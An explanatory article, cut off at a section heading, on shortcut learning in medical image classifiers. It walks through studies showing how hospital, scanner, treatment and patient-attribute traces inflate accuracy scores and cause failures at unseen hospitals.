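# Hospital, scanner and demographic shortcuts in medical imaging AI, and whether they can be removed

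## What is a shortcut in a medical image classifier, and why does training produce one?

A medical image classifier is a computer program that takes an image of the body, such as a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a photograph of tissue under a microscope, and returns a probability that the patient has a given disease. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks. Developers supply thousands of images labelled with the diagnosis, and an algorithm adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. Nothing in this process restricts the network to the parts of the image that show disease. Images also carry traces of the hospital, the scanner, the treatment and the patient's age, sex and race. If one of these traces correlates with the disease in the training images, the network can use it to predict the diagnosis.

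Researchers call this shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around him. A model that depends on a shortcut can lose accuracy at a new hospital, and it can miss disease more often in some groups of patients than in others. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a literature review by Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, concluded that most machine-learning studies in the field neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

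### How developers train and score a classifier

A label is the answer the network should give for an image, here disease or no disease. It may come from a biopsy, but for several large X-ray collections, software extracted it from the radiologist's report. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes the network as having two parts, a backbone and a prediction layer. The backbone turns the image into a list of numbers, called features. The prediction layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability p.

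Standard training gives each image a penalty of −log p if the patient has the disease and −log(1 − p) if not, where p is the model's predicted probability of disease. Confident wrong answers therefore get large penalties. The algorithm changes the weights to lower the average penalty over the training set, a procedure called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The average is lowest when p equals the actual share of diseased patients among all images that look like this one in every respect, including a marker in the corner or the grain of the scanner.

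A hospital turns p into a decision by picking a threshold and flagging every patient whose p is above it. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients the model flags, and the false negative rate is the share of diseased patients it misses. Equalized odds requires both rates to be the same in every patient group. A fairness gap is the difference in one of these rates between two groups. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no threshold, is the probability that the model scores a random diseased patient above a random healthy one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

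AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged. Calibration is how closely the scores match the actual frequency of disease. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients who get a score of 20% have the disease. Calibration depends on prevalence, the share of patients in a hospital or group who have the disease.

Developers normally split their images at random, train a model on one part and test it on the rest. This test is in-distribution because both parts have the same hospitals, scanners and mix of patients. An out-of-distribution test uses images from a source the model has not seen. In medicine, testing a model on patients from institutions that contributed nothing to its training is called external validation. (A "validation set" in machine learning is different. It contains the images used to tune a model, which usually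 come from the training hospitals.) External validation is still uncommon. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models, which are large image encoders pretrained for reuse across many tasks. They could confirm independent external validation in 173 of the studies, and only 10 reported anything on calibration or uncertainty.

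### Shortcut, encoding and reliance

In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the shape, because it had learned position. A rule based on shape would have classified the training images just as well, and so would one based on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the images indicated which rule the developer wanted.

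Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that passes in-distribution tests but fails out-of-distribution ones. This is slightly too narrow for medicine, because some unwanted cues work at every hospital. A better definition is a feature that the model uses and that predicts the label in the training data, but is not a sign of the disease.

The last condition separates a shortcut from encoding. A model encodes an attribute, such as the patient's sex, if someone can recover it from the model's internal features. Researchers usually measure encoding, as in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, by freezing the backbone of a disease model, training a new prediction layer (a probe) on its features to predict the attribute, and reporting the probe's AUROC. Reliance is a stronger property than encoding. A model relies on an attribute if changing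 the attribute changes the model's output.

A model can encode an attribute, such as a patient's sex, without relying on it, as a small example in the spirit of Glocker and colleagues shows. Suppose a backbone produces two independent features of equal spread, x₁ and x₂, the disease score is x₁ + x₂, and x₁ − x₂ happens to give the patient's sex. A probe will recover sex perfectly from these features, but the disease score shows no trend with sex because the sum and the difference are uncorrelated. Whether the score relies on sex depends on the weights in the last layer, which a probe replaces with its own.

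Real models can behave this way. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained models to find pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, on two versions of one X-ray collection. One version exaggerated the age difference between patients with and without effusion, and the other removed it. They compared models from which age could be predicted equally well, to within about nine years. Performance differed by an average of 47% per decade of life in the models trained on the exaggerated data and by 1.6% in the others.

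A model can also rely on a feature such as age without using a shortcut. For example, it should raise its estimate of Alzheimer's disease when a scan shows an old brain.

### Where the signals come from

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) sorted what a hip X-ray can reveal besides fracture into five patient traits and fourteen "hospital process" variables, including the scanner model, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as urgent. Fifteen of these nineteen variables were associated with fracture in their data. A finer grouping separates the hospital, the acquisition protocol, the treatment and the patient, because each is connected to the label by a different route. In the diagrams below, an arrow means "influences". Developers want the model to use the route disease → visible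 pathology → image.

| Source | Example of a trace | Route that ties it to the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | side markers, image compression | share of sick patients ← hospital → image |
| Acquisition protocol | portable scanner | disease → severity → choice of scanner → image |
| Treatment | chest tube | disease → treatment → image |
| Patient attribute, as risk factor | signs of age | disease ← age → image |
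| Patient attribute, through sampling | skin colour | image ← race → entry into the data set ← disease |

Hospitals differ in whom they treat. In the pneumonia study by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, most X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York were bedside scans of inpatients, while all those from Indiana University's network came from outpatients. Labelling added to the difference because the software that read Mount Sinai's reports counted a case as positive even if the radiologist only raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other sites applied. A hospital's apparent prevalence can therefore partly reflect how its reports were labelled, and a network will learn this labelling effect along with any real difference in prevalence.

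Imaging protocol can also provide a shortcut when a model is trained and deployed at a single hospital. Patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department get a portable scan in bed, so the appearance of a portable scan is associated with severe illness. Among Mount Sinai's portable scans, 41.1% of those from inpatient wards had a pneumonia label, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department, and the two places used machines from different manufacturers.

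Signs of treatment are hard to fit into any definition of a shortcut based on failure at other hospitals. Doctors treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, with a chest tube, which is far easier to see than a thin rim of air. *"Shortcuts" Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023), counts chest tubes and the markers on portable intensive-care films among the typical shortcuts in radiology. Since hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, a classifier that relies on them might pass external validation, yet it would fail on untreated patients in the emergency department, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

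A patient attribute can be correlated with the label because of biology or because of how the data were sampled. Two things that are unrelated in the population become correlated in a data set if both affect which patients are included. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) points out that patients have a skin biopsy only if the first examination looked suspicious, so a collection with biopsy labels does not represent skin lesions in general. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) also considers unequal access to care. If patients from one racial group reach a dermatologist only when a lesion is already alarming, a higher share of their biopsies will show cancer, even where the disease is no more common among them. A network trained on these data learns to use skin colour to predict malignancy.

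### Two hospitals, worked out

Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 100 patients. Disease prevalence is 30% at A and 3% at B, so the pooled data contain 33 diseased patients (30 from A and 3 from B) and 167 healthy ones (70 from A and 97 from B). A model identifies the hospital from the scanner's traces alone and gives every patient from A a higher score than every patient from B.

AUROC compares each diseased patient with each healthy one, which makes 33 × 167 = 5,511 pairs. The model correctly ranks the 30 × 97 = 2,910 pairs in which the diseased patient comes from hospital A and the healthy one from hospital B. It ties the 30 × 70 + 3 × 97 = 2,391 pairs in which both patients come from the same hospital, and it ranks the remaining 210 incorrectly. The AUROC is (2,910 + 2,391/2) / 5,511, or about 0.745, so the model looks moderately useful on the pooled test even though it uses no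 information about any patient's body. Within either hospital, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

Suppose the image also shows a real finding, present in 80% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones at both hospitals. Its likelihood ratio is 80/20 = 4, so seeing it multiplies the odds of disease by four. At hospital A, the odds rise from 30:70 to 120:70, a probability of 63%. At hospital B, they rise from 3:97 to 12:97, a probability of 11%. Both figures are correct, and a doctor who knew how common the disease was at each hospital would reason the same way.

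Training pushes the network to use the hospital as well as the finding because doing so lowers the average penalty. The lowest average penalty it can reach is 0.338 (using natural logarithms) with the finding alone and 0.279 with both. The pooled AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.88, although within each hospital it stays at 0.80. A developer who compares the two models on pooled test images from hospitals A and B will find that the one with the shortcut does better on both measures.

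Then a third hospital, C, starts using the model. It has bought the same scanner as A, and its patients resemble B's.

| | Finding present | Finding absent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at A | 63% | 9.7% |
| Correct at B | 11% | 0.8% |
| Model's output at C | 63% | 9.7% |
| Correct at C | 11% | 0.8% |

With a threshold of 50%, the model flags about 22 of every 100 patients at C, and only two or three of them have the disease. The model would do worse at a hospital with B's scanner and A's patients, where it would give a probability of 11% when 63% is right, flag nobody and miss all 30 cases. The AUROC at either new hospital would still be 0.80, because the error shifts all patients' scores there together, so a study that reported only AUROC would not reveal the problem. At the same threshold, the model catches 80% of the diseased patients at A and none at B, so it violates equalized odds between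 them even though it is calibrated at both.

Zech and colleagues found this effect in real data. Pneumonia labels had a prevalence of 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), so ranking patients by hospital alone gave a pooled AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. It scored 0.815 at Indiana, which had contributed no training data. The network did no better within either training hospital than at Indiana, so most of the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 seems to come from an inflated pooled score, although people often cite it as a loss of skill at a new hospital.

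### Why training prefers the shortcut, and why more data does not help

The worked example assumes that the model learns the real finding completely and adds the hospital on top. In practice, the model may learn the shortcut at the expense of the finding. Zech and colleagues tested this by sampling training sets that differed only in how unevenly pneumonia was split between the two hospitals. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at each, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 at Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. The drop at Indiana suggests that the network had learned less about lungs, but it is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, also found that reliance on a shortcut depended on how strongly it was associated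 with the label in training.

Training produces shortcuts partly because some features are easier to extract than others. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can compute it from the input. In synthetic data where the two conflicted, networks over-relied on the more available but less predictive feature. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar preference in image tasks that depend on texture, where networks learned from a few coarse features although the many fine ones predicted better. A scanner's overall contrast is coarse and present in every image, while the signs of early pneumonia are fine and present in only some.

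*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) identifies the penalty as another cause of shortcut learning. This helps explain why a network keeps using a shortcut after it has had time to find the better feature, which ease of learning does not explain. Even after every training image is on the right side of the boundary, −log p keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training continues to widen the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples. A shortcut can help widen the margin, so the network may give it weight even where the real sign alone classifies every training image correctly.

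Adding more patients from A and B does not change this. It only makes the estimates of 63% and 11%, which were already correct, more precise. Patients in whom scanner and prevalence are not linked could expose the shortcut, but A and B have none. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact account of the effect of data volume. In its theory, a network learns a more complex feature only when the benefit of a better fit outweighs the added complexity, and that benefit grows with the number of examples. More data can therefore lead the network to drop a crude shortcut that predicts worse than the real sign, but it can also lead the network to learn a complicated environmental cue that it would have ignored in a small data set. The tests used a semi-synthetic benchmark, so how often each case arises in hospitals is unknown.

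Adding a second hospital's images to the training data can create a shortcut. Hospital identity can't help predict disease within one hospital, but it can when two hospitals with different disease prevalences are pooled. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on four public chest X-ray collections, singly and in pairs, to predict nine labels. They scored each model on whichever group it did worst on among the diseased and healthy patients at each of two hospitals. In 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), adding images from the second hospital lowered that score, even though the test included patients from that hospital. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose for patients whose label could be guessed correctly from the hospital alone and fell for the others, as it would if the models used the shortcut. The score did not fall in the other 57% of comparisons, so pooling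 is still often worth doing.

Training still rewards shortcuts when developers use larger pretrained models. A developer who uses a foundation model typically trains a small prediction layer on its frozen features, and that layer minimises the same penalty. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) argues that if the features reveal the hospital and the hospital predicts the label, training does not discourage the layer from using it.

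### When the attribute is also a risk factor

Hospital identity is easy to classify as a shortcut because the scanner does not cause the disease, but age is harder to classify. Jones and colleagues discuss predicting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Age raises the risk of Alzheimer's, the link will hold at other hospitals, and a model that ignored age would perform worse, so standard training is the right method. In their skin-cancer example, the link between race and malignancy comes from differences in access to care, and a model that learns it will be miscalibrated wherever access is more equal.

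An attribute can be linked to a disease partly by biology and partly by how the data set's patients were recruited. Suppose people over 70 have twice the odds of a disease, and a hospital takes most of its healthy images from a screening programme for its own staff, few of whom are that old. The over-70s in the data might then have ten times the odds, and the network learns that factor of ten. A factor of two comes from biology and the remaining factor of five from recruitment, but the network picks up both from the same wrinkles and thinning bone.

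Brown and colleagues treat the effect of an attribute as such a sum, and use "shortcut learning" only for the part that affects fairness without considerably improving performance. The user decides what counts as considerable. But the recruitment factor also improves performance on any test set recruited in the same way, so the definition works only if the test patients have a realistic mix of ages.

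Jones and colleagues constructed pairs of cases, one in which the link is legitimate and one in which it is not, that produce the same pattern of images and labels. A developer therefore cannot tell from the training data alone which case they have. As a rule of thumb, Jones and colleagues suggest imagining the setting where the model will be used, without the known distortions, and asking whether the link would still be there. Answering requires knowledge of the disease and of how the hospital gathered its patients.

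## How do hospital and scanner signals end up in a diagnosis?

A hospital signal affects a diagnosis in two stages. Equipment and staff leave a trace in the image, and the model then learns to rely on that trace because it predicts the label. Researchers can demonstrate the first stage, encoding, by training a network to identify the hospital or scanner. The second stage, reliance, is harder to demonstrate because it requires testing the model on data in which the trace and the disease are no longer correlated, or editing the trace and measuring how much the output changes. The well-known cases in radiology differ in how much evidence of reliance they have.

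### How an image picks up traces of its hospital

The first signals come from how a technician positions the patient. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) compared collections of chest X-rays from patients with and without COVID-19. The shoulders tended to touch the upper border of the image in infected patients and to lie slightly lower in the others. The direction of the beam can also differ, because it usually passes from back to front in patients who can stand and from front to back in patients in bed.

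Technicians also place a metal token in the corner of the field of view to mark the left or right side, and hospitals use different tokens. The detector adds its own noise. Software then adjusts the contrast, prints text on the image and compresses the file. Zech and colleagues suspected that processing and compression helped their networks to recognise hospitals, but did not test either separately.

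Some of these differences go unnoticed even though they are large. At Mount Sinai Hospital, the inpatient wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted greys, so air looked white. Zech and colleagues discovered this only when they checked the images by hand, after a network had assigned all 6,254 portable scans in the test set to the correct department.

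A network trained by Zech and colleagues correctly identified the source hospital for 99.95% of test images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.59% of those from Indiana. The tokens helped, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When Zech and colleagues divided the network's final feature map into 49 squares, an average of 36 squares were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. That count somewhat overstates how widely the signal is spread, because each square also reflects pixels well outside it.

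Printed text is easy to remove from an image, and a network may do just as well without it. Physics World describes an experiment in which a network trained to find abnormalities on radiographs scored an AUROC of 0.844 with the text labels visible and 0.857 with them covered. A network that saw only the labels scored 0.638, so the labels carried some information about the diagnosis. These scores don't show how much the network trained on the original images relied on the labels. Testing this would require changing the labels while leaving the rest of each image the same.

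### From recognising the hospital to predicting pneumonia

The pneumonia study of 2018 was one of the first to test whether a chest X-ray network worked at other hospitals. Its best-known result, the gap between the pooled test score and the Indiana score, is weak evidence that the network relied on hospital signals, because differences in pneumonia prevalence inflated the pooled score. A network trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there, 0.717 at the NIH and 0.756 at Indiana. One trained only at the NIH scored 0.750 there, 0.695 at Mount Sinai and 0.725 at Indiana. Only the two drops between Mount Sinai and the NIH were statistically significant, and differences in patients and labelling could also explain them.

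The Mount Sinai network reached 0.862 on the pooled test from both hospitals, higher than its result at either one. It must have generally given Mount Sinai patients higher scores than NIH patients, although it had never trained on an NIH image. Sicker patients or the look of portable scans could produce this pattern, so an inflated pooled score does not prove that a network learned to tell the hospitals apart.

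The experiment that altered pneumonia prevalence is much better evidence. Zech and colleagues trained networks on five datasets, including one with the cases split evenly between Mount Sinai and the NIH, one with nearly all of them at Mount Sinai, and two with most of them at the NIH.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC, pooled test | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
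| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The last two rows matter most. Mount Sinai's patients really were sicker, so a network might have good medical reasons to rate them as more likely to have pneumonia. But the pooled score also rose when the researchers put most of the pneumonia at the NIH. Severity of illness cannot explain a gain both when Mount Sinai had most of the pneumonia and when the NIH did, but reliance on the hospital can. The losses at Indiana are less certain because the confidence intervals for the balanced and unbalanced networks overlap.

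### What remained of a hip fracture detector after matching

Badgeley and colleagues tested reliance by changing the test patients instead of the model. They used 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai's health system, 3% of which showed a fracture. Their models identified the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00 and predicted whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority with an AUROC of 0.79. The fracture model scored 0.78. The hospital process variables alone predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the result.

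The researchers then built test sets that paired each fracture image with a fracture-free image as similar as possible on the recorded variables. If a model detects the broken bone itself, this matching should barely lower its performance. The AUROC remained 0.77 when the paired images were chosen at random and was 0.76 when they were matched on age and sex. Adding body mass index, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67. Also matching on the hospital process variables lowered it to 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), which is indistinguishable from guessing.

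The model had therefore relied almost entirely on patient and process variables. Their separate contributions are harder to determine because matching on symptoms also happened to equalise the fracture rate on the two most common scanners, so the scanner may account for part of the drop to 0.67.

The design of the model also made this outcome likely. Badgeley and colleagues took a network pretrained on everyday photographs and, without training it further, reduced its features to the ten directions in which the X-rays varied most. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten. The classifier's inputs therefore contained plenty of information about the scanner and perhaps very little about thin fracture lines.

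A second hip fracture model, built by Gale and colleagues in Australia, passed the same test, scoring 0.99 both before and after matching. Its training set had about twice as many images as the Mount Sinai model's, more fractures and partly hand-checked labels. A separate network first cropped each image to the hip joint, and the classifier received the joint at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, whereas the Mount Sinai model received the whole image at 299 × 299. The test was less strict because the Australian data had fewer recorded variables to match on, but the result shows that a hip fracture model can work without the variables the Mount Sinai model relied on. The comparison cannot show which difference was responsible.

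A model that relies on patient traits can cause errors even when those traits are real risk factors. Suppose a recent fall triples the odds of a fracture. If the model has already raised its score because of an image feature associated with falls, and the doctor then triples the odds, the fall counts twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated such a doctor with a formula that treats the image score and the patient's details as independent evidence. The formula reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

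### When every positive comes from one source

In 2020, many groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Images of infected patients were scarce, so developers took them from one collection and the negatives from another. DeGrave and colleagues built their dataset the same way. Their positives were 408 images that volunteers had gathered from journal figures and websites, and their negatives came from the NIH's collection of 112,120 X-rays, which ends in 2015, before the disease existed.

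They call this near worst-case confounding. When two hospitals differ in prevalence, each still has some sick and some healthy patients, so a network that relies on the hospital alone makes errors, which it can reduce by using the lungs. Here the training set had no infected patients from the NIH and no uninfected patients from the other source, so a network could classify every training image correctly just by recognising the source. Giving more weight to the exceptions is impossible because there are none. Training the network to ignore the source does not help either, because the source and the diagnosis are the same variable in this data, and the network would have to ignore the diagnosis too.

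The networks did very well on new images from the same two collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks had the same problem. The original networks still had it when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so mismatched labels between collections are an unlikely cause. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team trained and audited hundreds of variants, and the choice of architecture made little difference.

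A drop in performance on new data does not show which features a network used, so the researchers looked for them in three ways. They first used saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its estimated contribution to the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows, image corners and the diaphragm, none of which a radiologist would use to diagnose COVID-19.

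Next they trained a pair of image-generating networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks made the lungs more or less opaque, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders. The COVID-19 classifiers usually assigned the converted images to the opposite class, so the networks had changed features that the classifiers relied on. Because the lungs and markers changed together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

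Editing one feature of an image at a time can show whether a model relies on that feature. When researchers pasted the side marker from a COVID-positive image onto a negative one, the model's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million (a log-odds increase of 13.85). The opposite swap divided the odds by about 280 (a log-odds decrease of 5.63). The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. Moving the shoulders of a negative image up to the top corners multiplied its odds by about 700. These results are direct evidence of reliance, but they come from individual images and do not show how often a marker decides a prediction.

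DeGrave and colleagues had expected networks trained on the Valencia images to do better elsewhere, because the positives and negatives came from the same region and one research team had published both. But these networks also did well on their own data and badly on the American set. The negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, at different times, and these differences were apparently enough to cause the problem.

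External validation can also miss a shortcut. Networks that recognised the patient's sex or the direction of the beam in one collection could do so in the other. If either is associated with COVID-19 in both places, using it will raise a network's score at the new hospital too. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. They inferred this from how far performance fell and which cues still worked in the other collection, but did not measure the share directly.

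*Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.76 for a COVID-19 classifier trained on patients from a single institution. The AUROC fell to 0.67 on a second group of patients from the same institution. Since the hospital had not changed, a drop on new data does not by itself show that a model relies on a hospital shortcut.

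How a collection is assembled also affects which shortcuts it contains. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each respond to one specific image property, such as sharpness, and checked whether each could separate the COVID-19 images in a collection from the rest. Sharpness and contrast each revealed the label in COVIDx, a widely available collection that computer scientists had assembled, but neither did in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This test shows which shortcuts a diagnostic model could use before anyone trains one.

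These models probably did little harm to patients. In a 2021 article by the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave said it was "safe to assume" that they were rarely or never used clinically, partly because doctors had a laboratory test. At least one model, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether those hospitals used it for more than research.

### When the treatment stands in for the disease

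Chest drains leave a signal in the image that is unrelated to the scanner, and they are easy to detect. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), an AI coding agent designed a drain detector that trained for 30 minutes on one graphics card. The detector found every drain in its test set and classified 97.1% of the images correctly. This shows only that a network can encode the presence of a drain.

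In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues studied whether classifiers rely on chest drains to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. They trained the classifiers on CheXpert, Stanford's public X-ray collection, and tested them on 300 patients with pneumothorax and 300 without pneumothorax or a drain. The classifiers scored 0.85 when all the pneumothorax patients had drains and 0.77 when none did. These scores suggest that the classifiers used both the drain and the lung, because a model that detected only drains would have scored 1.0 and 0.5. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) had found a wider gap in the NIH collection, 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without.

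The same classifiers did worse on NIH images, mostly because of untreated patients. AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.66 for these patients, but only from 0.85 to 0.81 for patients treated with drains. The classifiers' use of drains transferred better than anything else they had learned, so a hospital that validated such a model mostly on treated patients would find that it performed nearly as well as on its original data.

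Patients with drains may differ in other ways, such as how large the collapse is, but a harder test in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* largely answers this objection. In its training set, three quarters of the pneumothorax cases had drains, compared with one quarter of the other patients. A standard network then scored 0.995 at separating pneumothorax with a drain from healthy lungs without one, but 0.23 at separating untreated pneumothorax from patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax.

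An AUC of 0.23 means that the network gave the higher score to the patient without the disease in 77% of pairs. Small or faint collapses could lower the AUC towards 0.5, but for it to fall below that, something must have raised the scores of the wrong patients, most likely the drain. The experiment exaggerates the problem because the researchers built the association into the training data and kept only the images for which a drain classifier was most confident, so the drains were probably easier to see than usual. A classifier built on a large pretrained encoder also overestimated the risk for patients with drains and underestimated it for those without.

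### A diagnosis with nothing to find

In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided refried beans or beer. A knee X-ray should contain no valid sign of either. The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of knee disease, and Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* puts their number at more than 25,000. The networks reached an AUROC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*.

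Since diet leaves no direct mark on a knee, the networks must have relied on something else, which the study design does not identify. The researchers point to X-ray equipment and clinical sites, since patients at different sites could well have different eating habits. Some of the beer score might also come from patients' sex, because men on average drink more beer than women and have larger knees.

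When the team removed differences between manufacturers or sites, the networks still made predictions from other patterns. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes the attempts at correction as only marginally successful. This would be expected if many weak cues each carry part of the same information, because training a network without one cue makes it rely more on the others.

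The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Hill and colleagues took this only as evidence that the networks encode the year, writing that the result "merely establishes potential".

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) calls the saliency maps that accompanied the bean predictions spurious. A map can highlight parts of a knee even when the knee cannot show what the model is predicting, so a plausible-looking map is poor evidence that a model has found a real sign.

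### Devices of the same model

Most of this evidence comes from X-rays, but other images carry similar traces. Pathology slides differ in staining and in the scanner that digitised them. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues cite an earlier study showing that adding surgical pen marks to photographs of skin lesions could reverse a network's answer.

A study of photoacoustic imaging provides the clearest separation so far between encoding a scanner signal and relying on it. In this technique, a laser pulse slightly heats tissue, which expands and emits ultrasound that an array of sensors records. The resulting map of light absorption can show how much blood and oxygen the tissue contains. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, compared four devices of the same commercial model, so differences between brands could not affect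 the results.

Each device still left distinctive traces in its images. The devices differed in how much energy their lasers put out at each wavelength, how much thermal noise their sensors had, and how strong a signal the probe's membrane gave. One device had four broken sensors, which produced streaks, and also had a ring-shaped pattern of electrical noise. In another, every eighth sensor responded slightly too early.

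The researchers had calf images of 295 people from two of the devices. Of these people, 153 had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the leg arteries. The team repaired the sensor errors, reduced the noise and aligned the depth of the skin. A statistical measure of how strongly the images depended on the device fell from 0.440 to 0.189, but the corresponding figure for the disease was only 0.043. A network could still identify the device with an AUROC of 1.0. Given a patch of 3 × 3 millimetres, about 1% of the picture, it scored 0.98 with all wavelengths and 0.74 with one. These patches were real crops, unlike the squares in the pneumonia study, so the device's signal must be present throughout the imaged tissue.

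Bender and colleagues then trained disease classifiers on data in which they controlled the correlation between device and disease. If each of two devices supplies half the patients and half of all patients are ill, a correlation of 0.5 means that 75% of the patients on one device have the disease and 25% of those on the other. A network trained at this correlation did well on test data with the same correlation, but its accuracy fell steadily as the correlation weakened or reversed. It missed more disease on one device and raised more false alarms on the other. When the correlation in the training data was perfect, the network's predictions depended only on the device.

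When device and label were uncorrelated in the training data, the classifier performed about equally on both devices, and its accuracy held regardless of how device and label were correlated in the test data. Its early and middle layers still contained much information about the device. The device's fingerprint was as easy to read as before, but it no longer helped predict the label.

Even a weak correlation brought the reliance back. Bias was already visible at 0.25, which under the same assumptions means a prevalence of 62.5% on one device and 37.5% on the other. Differences of that size can easily arise between two clinics, or by chance in a small study. The diagnosis was also hard, with an AUROC of about 0.77, while the device was very easy to recognise. Bender and colleagues expect the shortcut to matter less where the disease is easier to see. The two devices were different versions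 of the same device model, so part of the fingerprint may reflect the version.

Using a single device would not remove the risk entirely. Sensors wear out, engineers replace parts, and software updates change the processing. If a clinic scans its patients in one year and its healthy volunteers in the next, the state of the machine will predict the diagnosis.

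## What happens to tumour detection at a hospital the model has not seen?

When breast cancer spreads, it often reaches the lymph nodes near the breast first. To check for this spread, a laboratory cuts a node into thin slices and stains them with two dyes. Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most other tissue pink. A scanner then digitises the slide. The colours depend on the dyes, how long the tissue spends in them, how thick the slice is and which scanner is used, so the same tissue would look different at another hospital.

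Camelyon17-WILDS is a public benchmark for testing tumour detection at hospitals a model has not seen. It contains small images of lymph-node tissue from five Dutch hospitals, with equal numbers of tumour and normal images from each. Knowing the hospital therefore doesn't help a model predict the diagnosis, unlike in the pneumonia data from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Networks with standard training still lose much of their accuracy at a new hospital.

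### How the benchmark is built

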